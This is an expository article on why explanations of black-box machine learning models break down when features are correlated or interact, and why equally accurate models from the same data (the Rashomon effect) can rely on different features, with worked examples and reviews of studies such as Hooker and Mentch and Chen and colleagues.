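# Entangled Features in Black-Box Models, and Why Equally Accurate Models Give Different Explanations

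## What is a black-box model, and what counts as an explanation of it?

In machine learning, a black-box model is a predictive model that turns inputs into an output in a way a person cannot follow. Many methods explain such a model's predictions by identifying the inputs that mattered. These explanations are limited because the inputs may depend on one another so heavily that nobody can say what each one contributed, and because another model that is equally accurate on the same task may rely on different inputs.

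### Models, features and error

A model here is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A bank's loan model might take an applicant's income, existing debt and number of late payments, and return the probability that the applicant will default. Instead of writing this function by hand, the bank uses an algorithm that learns from past cases with known outcomes how to predict the outcome of a new one. This process is called training, and the past cases are the training data. Learning from cases with known outcomes is called supervised learning, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says most practical systems use it.

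Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gives the two usual choices. When the model sorts cases into classes, the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. When it predicts a quantity, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. A model can do well on its training data by fitting their quirks, so analysts hold some cases back and compute the average loss on those. This average is the test error, and a model is accurate if its test error is low.

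A model is called a black box if its calculations are too complicated for a human to understand or if it is proprietary (*The Secrets of Machine Learning*, 2019). A random forest is a black box because of its complexity. It consists of perhaps a hundred decision trees, each a branching chart of questions about the features, and the trees vote on the answer. Someone could read every tree and still not understand why the vote went as it did. COMPAS, a commercial model that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its maker keeps it secret. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) could study it only from outside, by fitting their own models to its published scores. Disclosing a secret model would make it understandable if it were simple, but disclosure does little to make a random forest understandable.

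In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sharply distinguishes adding explanations to an opaque model from using a model that people can follow from the start. The methods below add explanations, though most of them also work on simple models.

### Kinds of explanation

| Kind | What it provides | Example from a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Global importance | How much the model relies on each feature across all cases | "Debt matters most to this model's accuracy, then income." |
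| Local attribution | A number for each feature's contribution to one prediction | "Your income lowered your score by 40 points." |
| Partial dependence plot | A curve of the average prediction as one feature varies | "Average predicted risk falls as income rises, then levels off." |
| Local surrogate | A simple model that imitates the black box near one case | "For applicants much like you, the score is roughly a weighted sum of income and debt." |
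| Counterfactual | A change of input that would have changed the decision | "With two fewer late payments, the model would have approved you." |

Permutation importance is the standard measure of global importance. The analyst takes one feature, say income, and shuffles its values among the applicants, so that each applicant now carries somebody else's income. The overall spread of incomes stays the same, but income no longer holds any information about who defaults. The analyst then runs the unchanged model on the shuffled data and compares the losses:

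$$
\text{importance of a feature}=\frac{\text{loss after shuffling that feature}}{\text{loss on the original data}}
$$

If the model misclassifies 10% of applicants before the shuffle and 15% after it, the importance of income is 1.5. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss. Some analysts use the difference between the two losses instead, and Fisher and colleagues report that many of their results hold either way. They also distinguish this measure from the older practice of deleting the feature, training a second model and comparing the two. Because that comparison involves two models, it cannot measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

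SHAP is a family of methods for local attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are features and the winnings are the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for this applicant. Start with the average, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and note how far each revelation moves the expected prediction. Because the order of revelation can affect the result, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

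$$
\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]
$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The attributions $\phi_i$ add up to the whole gap.

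For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$ if the features are independent. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every thousand of income, and the average income is 50 thousand. For an applicant who earns 30 thousand, the attribution for income is 2 × (30 − 50), or −40 points.

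Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with three reasonable properties. The attributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not settle what "the expected prediction when only some features are known" should mean, and much of the argument over SHAP concerns that choice.

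LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is a local surrogate. It generates many altered copies of one case, obtains the black box's prediction for each copy, and gives the copies that resemble the original more weight. It then fits a short linear formula to those predictions. In symbols, it looks for

$$
\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)
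$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The aim is an explanation faithful to the model near $x$, and it may be quite wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier turned out to depend on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test error had given no hint of this.

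To draw a partial dependence plot, an analyst sets every applicant's income to one value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Fisher and colleagues caution that the plots are hard to interpret when the model contains interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If higher income lowers the predicted risk for one group and raises it for another, the averaged curve may be flat. Counterfactuals are more practical for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again.

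### The model, the data and the cause

An explanation may be meant to describe what the model does, what the data show, or what causes the outcome. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which these descriptions differ. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly describes the model, and it fits the data, since the asthmatic patients did die less often. But it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects against death, because those patients presumably survived thanks to more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw that treatment from them.

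The difference between the first two questions reappears in SHAP's choice of $v$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of handling unknown features. The interventional way draws their values from the whole population, ignoring any link to the known features, while the observational way draws them from people who share the known values.

In an invented example, a model predicts risk as 3 × debt and does not use late payments, but the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Both are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the applicant has a value of 1 on each, so the prediction is 3, against an average of 0. The interventional attribution gives all 3 to debt and none to late payments. The observational attribution averages over the order in which the features are considered. If late payments are considered first, they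 raise the expected debt to 0.8 and the expected prediction to 2.4. If they are considered second, they add nothing. Late payments therefore receive the average of 2.4 and 0, which is 1.2, and debt receives the remaining 1.8.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional values assigned body mass index no credit, but the observational values assigned it some because it correlates with the features the model used.

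They think the purpose should decide which to prefer, and they ran an experiment for each purpose. For a refused borrower, the thing to explain is the bank's own model. Using records from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to the population average in order of rank. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that resetting it produces. The experiment still illustrates that advice to change a feature the model ignores is useless to the applicant.

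The other experiment concerned biological discovery, where the particular model is only a means. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear method that keeps few features and tends to pick one from each correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values because they spread credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. However, the test scored the values against a list of causal genes, which is already closer to the third question. Spreading credit across a correlated group also gives credit to genes that have no effect on the response. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the right way to connect a model to the Shapley value remains controversial.

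Despite its name, the interventional version does not answer the causal question, because it changes one input to the model without accounting for how that change would affect the others. A real rise in income, for example, might also reduce the applicant's debt. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works through a linear model with two correlated features under different assumptions about the source of the correlation. If a common cause drives both features, the causal attribution is the same as the interventional one. If each feature influences the other, it is the same as the observational one. If influence runs in only one direction, the formula differs from both. The model and the correlation can be identical in all these cases, so choosing among them requires knowledge from outside the data.

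### Breiman's Rashomon effect

All of these methods begin with a single model. Breiman questioned that starting point in a 2001 paper. He used the term "Rashomon effect" for situations in which many different equations reach about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. Later researchers call the collection of near-optimal models a Rashomon set.

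His first illustration uses linear regression. Suppose there are 30 variables and an analyst wants the best equation with five of them. About 140,000 five-variable subsets compete. The analyst normally keeps the one with the lowest error, but many others usually come within 1% of it. Breiman printed three equations with errors that close together:

$$
y = 2.1 + 3.8x_3 - 0.6x_8 + 83.2x_{12} - 2.1x_{17} + 3.2x_{27}
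$$

$$
y = -8.9 + 4.6x_5 + 0.01x_6 + 12.0x_{15} + 17.5x_{21} + 0.2x_{22}
$$

$$
y = -76.7 + 9.3x_2 + 22.0x_7 - 13.2x_8 + 3.4x_{11} + 7.2x_{28}
$$

Together, the equations contain 14 variables. Only $x_8$ appears twice, and its coefficient in the third equation is 22 times its coefficient in the first. Breiman did not name a dataset behind the equations, so they are best read as an illustration of the problem.

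Breiman's other examples came from his own experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three dimensions, each time from new random starting weights. The runs settled into 32 distinct minima, each a different version of the network. These versions gave different pictures of the data but had about equal test errors. Breiman reported these experiments in a few sentences and did not measure how far the trees or networks differed, so the experiments show that the effect occurs but not how large it is.

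In a comment on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac gave another example. He had built a scorecard from 36 candidate characteristics. Every model that used between 27 and 36 of them performed equally well on the test sample, and he chose the smallest. He also doubted that a feature's importance could be measured at all, arguing that if a feature is important in one accurate black box, somebody can build an equally accurate one without it. He had long experience with such competing models but offered no proof.

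One of Breiman's medical examples connects this multiplicity to dependence among features. The data recorded 19 features of 155 hepatitis patients and whether each patient survived. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the usual linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Features 12 and 17 had the highest permutation importance in the forest. A forest that used only feature 12 or only feature 17 had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two features were highly correlated, and Breiman concluded that either could substitute for the other.

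Breiman used this to explain an older result from Bradley Efron and Persi Diaconis, who had resampled the same data 500 times and found that none of the four features in the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the samples. He argued that features 12 and 17 kept displacing each other. Efron replied that one or the other had appeared in 60% of the samples, barely more often than feature 19 did by itself, and asked in what sense any of them was important. Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition, and that it depends partly on how the inputs are related to each other.

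The hepatitis data thus show two reasons why an accurate model may not have a single explanation. First, when features within a single model depend on each other or interact, there may be no unique way to divide a prediction among them. Second, the data may support several models that predict equally well but rely on different features. *Testing machine learning explanation techniques*, published by O'Reilly and written by staff of the software company H2O.ai, illustrates both with a refused credit card application. The model may have based its decision on a weighted mixture of debt, savings and credit history, but the lender has to give reasons one feature at a time. A very similar model could refuse the same applicant and yield different reasons.

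## Why do entangled features resist plain explanation?

### Dependence, interaction and coupling through training

Engineers and statisticians use the word "entangled" for three different things. The first is dependence in the data, such as when loan applicants' income and debt rise and fall together. The second is interaction in the model, where the effect of income on predicted risk can vary with debt. The third comes from training. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on Google engineers' experience maintaining machine learning systems, report in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that if the values of one input change, or somebody adds or removes an input, the model may come to use all its other inputs differently. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they also apply it to learning settings and data selection.

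Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ has no interaction, no matter how strongly $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend on each other in the data. But $f = x_1x_2$ has an interaction even if the features are independent, as when separate coin tosses determine their values.

Features are often coupled through training because they are statistically dependent. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, both features are standardized, and their correlation is 0.8. A linear regression on both features gives each a weight of 1. If $x_2$ is dropped and the model is retrained, the weight of $x_1$ rises to 1.8, because $x_1$ also partly predicts $x_2$. If the features were uncorrelated, the weight would stay at 1, so Sculley and colleagues overstate their principle when they write that no inputs are ever really independent. They offer it as a lesson from practice and report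 no experiment. Still, some learning methods couple even independent features. For example, a decision tree limited to ten splits has fewer left for income if it uses more on debt.

An explanation of last month's model may be wrong for this month's, even if nobody changed the feature it names. Sculley and colleagues also warn that when two features are strongly correlated but one is more directly causal, many learning methods credit both equally or pick the wrong one. The model then becomes unreliable if the correlation changes.

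### What one number per feature hides about an interaction

Take the model $f = x_1x_2$ and suppose that the features are independent and average zero. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is 0. Revealing $x_1$ alone leaves the expected prediction at 0, because $x_2$ averages zero. Revealing $x_2$ after that moves the prediction all the way to $x_1x_2$, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order $x_1$ gets all of it. The average over the two orders is

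$$
\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,x_1x_2=\frac{x_1x_2}{2}
$$

Each feature receives half the product. The following cases show how little that reveals about the effect of changing a feature.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP value of each feature | Change in prediction if $x_1$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | +6 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

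The attributions correctly divide the prediction among the features. But someone who reads that $x_1$ contributed +3 will probably assume that a higher $x_1$ means a higher prediction, and in the second row a higher $x_1$ lowers it. The sign of the effect depends on $x_2$, which the attribution for $x_1$ doesn't show. A partial dependence plot doesn't show it either, because the averaged curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero.

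An analyst could report interactions as well as single features, but there may be too many interactions to list. A model with $d$ features has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs and $2^d-d-1$ groups of two or more. Ten features give 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while fifty give 1,225 pairs and about 1.1 quadrillion groups. A trained model may use only a few of these, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

Interaction indices measure how much a group of features contributes beyond its members taken separately. For a model with two features, the Shapley version is

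$$
I_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)
$$

where $v$ is again the expected prediction when only the listed features are known. For the product model this equals $x_1x_2$, so the index correctly assigns the whole prediction to the pair. With more features, the index averages such differences over the sets of other features already revealed. Friedman's H-statistic is a global alternative. It measures how much of the variation in a two-feature partial dependence plot remains after subtracting the two one-feature plots.

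In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) tested such indices on models trained on data from synthetic functions with known interactions. Of the pairs that the dedicated indices ranked highest, 91 to 95% were real interactions. The indices thus do well at finding which features interact and how strongly.

Interaction indices do less well at showing what kind of interaction is present. Suppose that half of all applicants have a late payment and, independently, half have high debt. One lender's model flags applicants with either warning sign, and another's flags only those with both. For an applicant with both signs, the either-sign model has an interaction value of $1-1-1+\tfrac34=-\tfrac14$. For an applicant with a late payment and low debt, the both-signs model has a value of $0-\tfrac12-0+\tfrac14=-\tfrac14$. The values are the same even though the situations are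 opposite: a late payment is enough on its own in the either-sign model but has no effect without high debt in the both-signs model.

In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished this substitution from this switching off. Oh proposes labels that also compare a feature's effect by itself with its effect in the given case. These labels identified the two situations correctly about 75% of the time. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. In a medical-insurance model, for example, smoking had a large effect by itself, but the interaction part of its effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30. The user has to choose the smallest effect worth noticing, and a different threshold would change these percentages.

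The computation needed to check every pair of features grows with the square of the number of features. For a single prediction with 50 features and 100 comparison cases, it takes 122,500 evaluations in which two features change together. Oh reduces this by first measuring how much each feature interacts with all the others combined, then testing only the 66 pairs among the 12 features that interact most.

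### Shuffling and impossible cases

Like permutation importance and SHAP as most people compute it, Oh's method replaces a feature's value with one from another case. The result looks like an ordinary case if the features are independent, but it may be an impossible one if they depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model returns a prediction for the pregnant men, but nothing in its training data shows what that prediction should be.

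To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula that they knew:

$$
y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}
$$

All features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be correlated. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases and ranked the features by permutation importance. When the features were independent, the rankings matched the coefficients. When the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9, those two ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in the forests and networks, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked above $x_9$, which has a larger one. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

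The linear regressions kept the right order throughout, and Hooker and Mentch proved why. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected increase in squared error after shuffling feature $j$ is

$$
2\hat\beta_j^{\,2}\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2
$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient. Correlation with other features does not appear in the formula. A linear model extends in a straight line beyond its data, and here the straight line was also the truth. Shuffling therefore misleads when dependence among the features coincides with a flexible model.

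Hooker and Mentch traced the error in forests with a simpler outcome, $y = x_1$ plus noise, and an irrelevant $x_2$ correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. The training cases lie along a diagonal, low with low and high with high. When a shuffle produces a case with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, some trees group it with the high-high training cases and others with the low-low ones. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changes the predictions, and $x_2$ looks important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks go wrong differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied much more between networks away from the diagonal than near it.

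Only part of the excess importance is an artefact of shuffling. Hooker and Mentch note that two correlated features with similar effects give a forest a stronger joint signal, so it splits on them more often. To that extent, the forest does rely on them more than the coefficients suggest.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and reused the same forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new one. The two procedures measure different things, because the new forest can use other features to make up for the lost temperature information. An analyst who selected features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

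Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) agree in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that these extrapolation errors are a flaw in importance measures that use unrestricted shuffling. Their co-author Rudin had earlier developed such a measure with Fisher and Dominici.

### Which Shapley value is right?

SHAP has the same difficulty in its treatment of unknown features. Many researchers call the interventional version marginal and the observational version conditional, after the distribution from which each draws the unknown values. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and a second feature $x_2$ are standardized, normally distributed, and have a correlation of 0.9. For a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the marginal version assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The conditional version uses the same averaging as in the example of debt and late payments, so it assigns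 half of 0.9, or 0.45, to $x_2$ and 0.55 to $x_1$.

With a correlation of $\rho$, the credits are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$, so they approach equality as $\rho$ approaches 1. Zhu and Apley (2025) show in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that global importance scores also approach equality. Averaging the squared attributions over all cases gives $x_1$ a score of $1-3\rho^2/4$ and $x_2$ a score of $\rho^2/4$. At a correlation of 0.9, these are 0.39 and 0.20, although the model never uses $x_2$.

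Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider any credit to $x_2$ a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers an analyst enters into the program. Income and debt may be linked in life, but the analyst can enter any combination of them. The inputs cause the program's output, and no other causal fact is needed to ask what would happen if one input changed while the others varied as usual. The marginal expectation answers this question. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to make it more conditional made it worse.

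Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they argued that the marginal version evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think each side is right about the other's faults. They illustrate the marginal version's fault with a model whose features are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3 = x_1x_2$. The marginal version draws $x_3$ separately, so almost every case it creates contradicts the definition of $x_3$. A dishonest developer can exploit such artificial cases. Slack and others, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial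 cases generated by KernelSHAP, a common way of computing SHAP. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

The conditional version requires the distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones, which means $2^d$ distributions for $d$ features. In practice the analyst has to build a second model of how the features depend on each other, and any errors in that model affect the explanation. The result also depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose $f = AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and average zero, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. Each gets an attribution of ½. Now add a feature $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$. The prediction moves from 0 to 1 as soon as $A$ and either copy are known, so $A$ gets the credit whenever it is not revealed first. Its attribution rises to ⅔, even though $C$ is redundant and unrelated to $A$, while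 $B$ and $C$ get ⅙ each. Kumar and colleagues point out that if $B$ were a protected characteristic and $C$ a harmless-looking proxy, two fairness audits of effectively the same function could report different numbers.

Even so, an auditor sometimes wants an explanation to credit a feature the model doesn't use. A lender may leave ethnicity out of a model that still tracks it through postal codes. Ethnicity then has a marginal attribution of zero but may have a nonzero conditional attribution. Chen and colleagues mention using conditional attributions to find such proxies, and add that a simple correlation analysis can also find them.

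Their own position, that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, settles much of the dispute. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, point out that the two versions estimate different quantities, so a difference between them does not mean that Shapley values have failed. When a refused borrower asks what the bank's program did with the application, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. But choosing the right quantity does not make it reliable. The marginal attribution is correct for the formula $f = x_1$ because the formula holds everywhere, but for a forest trained on correlated data, the same calculation averages in whatever the forest predicts for impossible applicants.

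Users may not know which quantity they have. Kumar and colleagues classify KernelSHAP as conditional in its definition and marginal in its computation.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much correlation it takes to disturb the usual explanation methods. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. The correlations were mostly weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model (which adds up many small trees) and a neural network. They applied SHAP, LIME,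 partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each model, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

They measured success by the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the top ten features and the ordering of the true weights. It equals 1 if the orderings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent, but when they were correlated the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. For comparison, moving the most important of ten features to last place and keeping the others in order gives a rank correlation of 0.45. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights dropped out of the top ten.

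Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and obscure what drives a model's behaviour. The experiment does not quite support that, because they compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data rather than with what each fitted model computes. If a forest has learned to rely on a correlated feature in place of an important one, an explanation that ranks the correlated feature first describes the forest correctly but still counts as a failure. The low scores therefore combine cases where the model learned something other than the true formula with cases where the explanation misdescribes the model.

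The theorem of Hooker and Mentch offers a way to separate the two. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, permutation importance ranks each feature by its squared fitted coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations. If this combination of model and method scores lower when the features are correlated, the fitted coefficients must have changed, because shuffling adds no error of its own. With 50,000 rows they should not change much. Even if the other features accounted for 99% of a standardized feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient would be only about 4.5% of the standard deviation of the noise. For forests and networks, a fairer test would apply each explanation method to the true formula as well as to the fitted model. If a method ranks the features correctly for the formula but wrongly for the forest, its ranking either reflects what the forest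 learned or is distorted by the forest's extrapolation.

The result is still useful to the many people who read an explanation of a model as a list of what drives the outcome. The true weights are the right standard for them, and even modest correlations made the ranking from a single run untrustworthy.

### Remedies and their costs

Nobody can cleanly divide credit between strongly dependent features, so an analyst can report them as a group. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups such as socioeconomic status and credit behaviour. Shuffling a group's features together keeps the combinations within it realistic. It also gives new information, because the individual scores don't determine the group's importance. Suppose the formula is $x_1 + x_2$, the two features have a correlation of 0.95, and shuffling either one alone scores 1. Shuffling both together then scores 3.9. With $x_1 - x_2$ the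 joint score is only 0.1, although each feature still scores 1 alone, so a group of features with opposing effects can look unimportant. Defining the groups can take substantial research when many features are correlated, and the groups may still depend on each other. An applicant who learns that "credit behaviour" led to a refusal also has less to act on than one who learns about two late payments.

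Removing redundant features is simpler. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining the model without each feature in turn and discarding those that make no difference. They describe a system that keeps both old and new product numbers as features and fails when somebody deletes the code that supplies the old ones. When two features are near-duplicates, each looks dispensable as long as the other is there, so the analyst has to drop one and then test again. The choice of which to drop is often arbitrary, and the one that stays will appear in every later explanation. An outside auditor who cannot retrain the model does not have this option.

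Chen and colleagues propose, as a direction for future work, rewriting the model in terms of underlying independent factors. The marginal and conditional Shapley values would then coincide, and changing one factor would not create unrealistic cases. However, the factors can be harder to interpret than the original features. For two standardized and normally distributed features, half their sum and half their difference are independent. Rewritten in these factors, the model $f = x_1$, which used one meaningful feature, becomes the half-sum plus the half-difference, each of which mixes both features.

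For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues found that choosing a different model can avoid the slow conditional calculation. In their simulated gene experiment, an Elastic Net, a linear method that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well with marginal attributions as the Lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while the conditional calculation took six hours. This helps researchers who are free to choose their model, but it doesn't help explain a model that a bank already uses.

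Conditional methods keep the model and restrict the shuffling. To measure the importance of income, for example, the analyst shuffles it only among applicants with similar debt. This avoids most impossible cases, but the groups of similar applicants become too broad when many features are correlated. Conditional shuffling also lowers the scores of correlated features. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.95 and $x_3$ is independent of both. Unrestricted shuffling scores the features in the proportion 1 : 1 : 0.25. Conditional shuffling multiplies the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $1-\rho^2$, which gives about 0.10 : 0.10 : 0.25 and ranks $x_3$ first, even though it has the smallest weight.

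Hooker and Mentch prefer conditional shuffling or retraining to ordinary shuffling, while Zhu and Apley consider underestimation as serious a fault as extrapolation. The low scores correctly show how little accuracy a lender would lose without $x_1$, since $x_2$ could replace most of what it contributes, but they are misleading as a measure of how far the prediction moves when $x_1$ changes. Sengupta and colleagues deliberately measure only the information that a feature adds to the features most closely related to it, and they condition on a small set of those to keep the estimation manageable. Their method did best when they had added near-duplicates to the data, and its results on real data were mixed.

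Accumulated local effects, a method that Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid large changes. The analyst divides the range of income into short intervals. For each applicant in an interval, the analyst computes the difference between the predictions at the interval's upper and lower ends, leaving the applicant's other features as they are. The analyst then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest to form a curve. No applicant's income moves far from its real value, so the model rarely extrapolates. For the three-feature model above, the variances of the curves are 1, 1 and 0.25, as they should be. The method also takes far less computation than Shapley values.

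The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is reliable for a feature whose effect adds to those of the other features, but less reliable when features both interact and depend on each other. For $f = x_1x_2$ with independent features that average zero, the local effects of $x_1$ cancel and the curve is flat. If the features are standardized and normal with correlation $\rho$, the curve becomes $\rho x_1^2/2$ plus a constant, so its shape depends on the data as well as the model. Zhu and Apley's newer measure adds up the differences along separate paths before averaging, so opposite effects do not cancel. In their comparisons, it agreed with marginal methods when the model extrapolated well and was closer to the truth than those methods when the model extrapolated badly, though they were testing their own method.

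Even small steps do not help if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, because any change to $x_1$ alone produces a case that cannot occur. The formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ give the same prediction for every real case, so no amount of real data can show which one a model should have learned.

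## Why can the same data yield several equally accurate models?

Exact copies of a feature are rare, but models can be viable alternatives even if their accuracy differs slightly. An analyst who treats a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy as negligible has to consider every model within that margin.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees with at most four levels of questions, and let $\hat L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on a dataset. If $\hat f$ has the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set for a tolerance $\epsilon$ is

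$$
\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\epsilon\}
$$

With a loss of one for each wrong answer, a tolerance of 0.01 admits every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class:

$$
\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{|\mathcal R(\epsilon)|}{|\mathcal F|}
$$

For a class with infinitely many models, volumes replace counts. *In Pursuit of Simplicity* (Semenova, 2024) also defines a true Rashomon set, which uses the expected loss over the whole population instead of the average loss on one dataset. Some definitions measure the tolerance from a satisfactory reference model rather than the best one, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026).

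The choice of model class and tolerance can change the Rashomon set a great deal. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on credit records from the scoring company FICO. The average test accuracy was 73.8% for a two-layer additive risk model, 73.1% for logistic regression and 69.7% for a random forest, with the other four between 72.0% and 72.7%. If the class were just these seven models, the set would contain two of them at a tolerance of one percentage point and six at a tolerance of two points. Without the additive model, logistic regression would be the most accurate, and the one-point set would grow from two models to four. A larger class can therefore have a smaller Rashomon set, because adding a more accurate model raises the accuracy that the others need to be included. The accuracies had margins of 1.7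 to 2.9 points over ten splits of the data, so a one-point tolerance is smaller than any of these margins.

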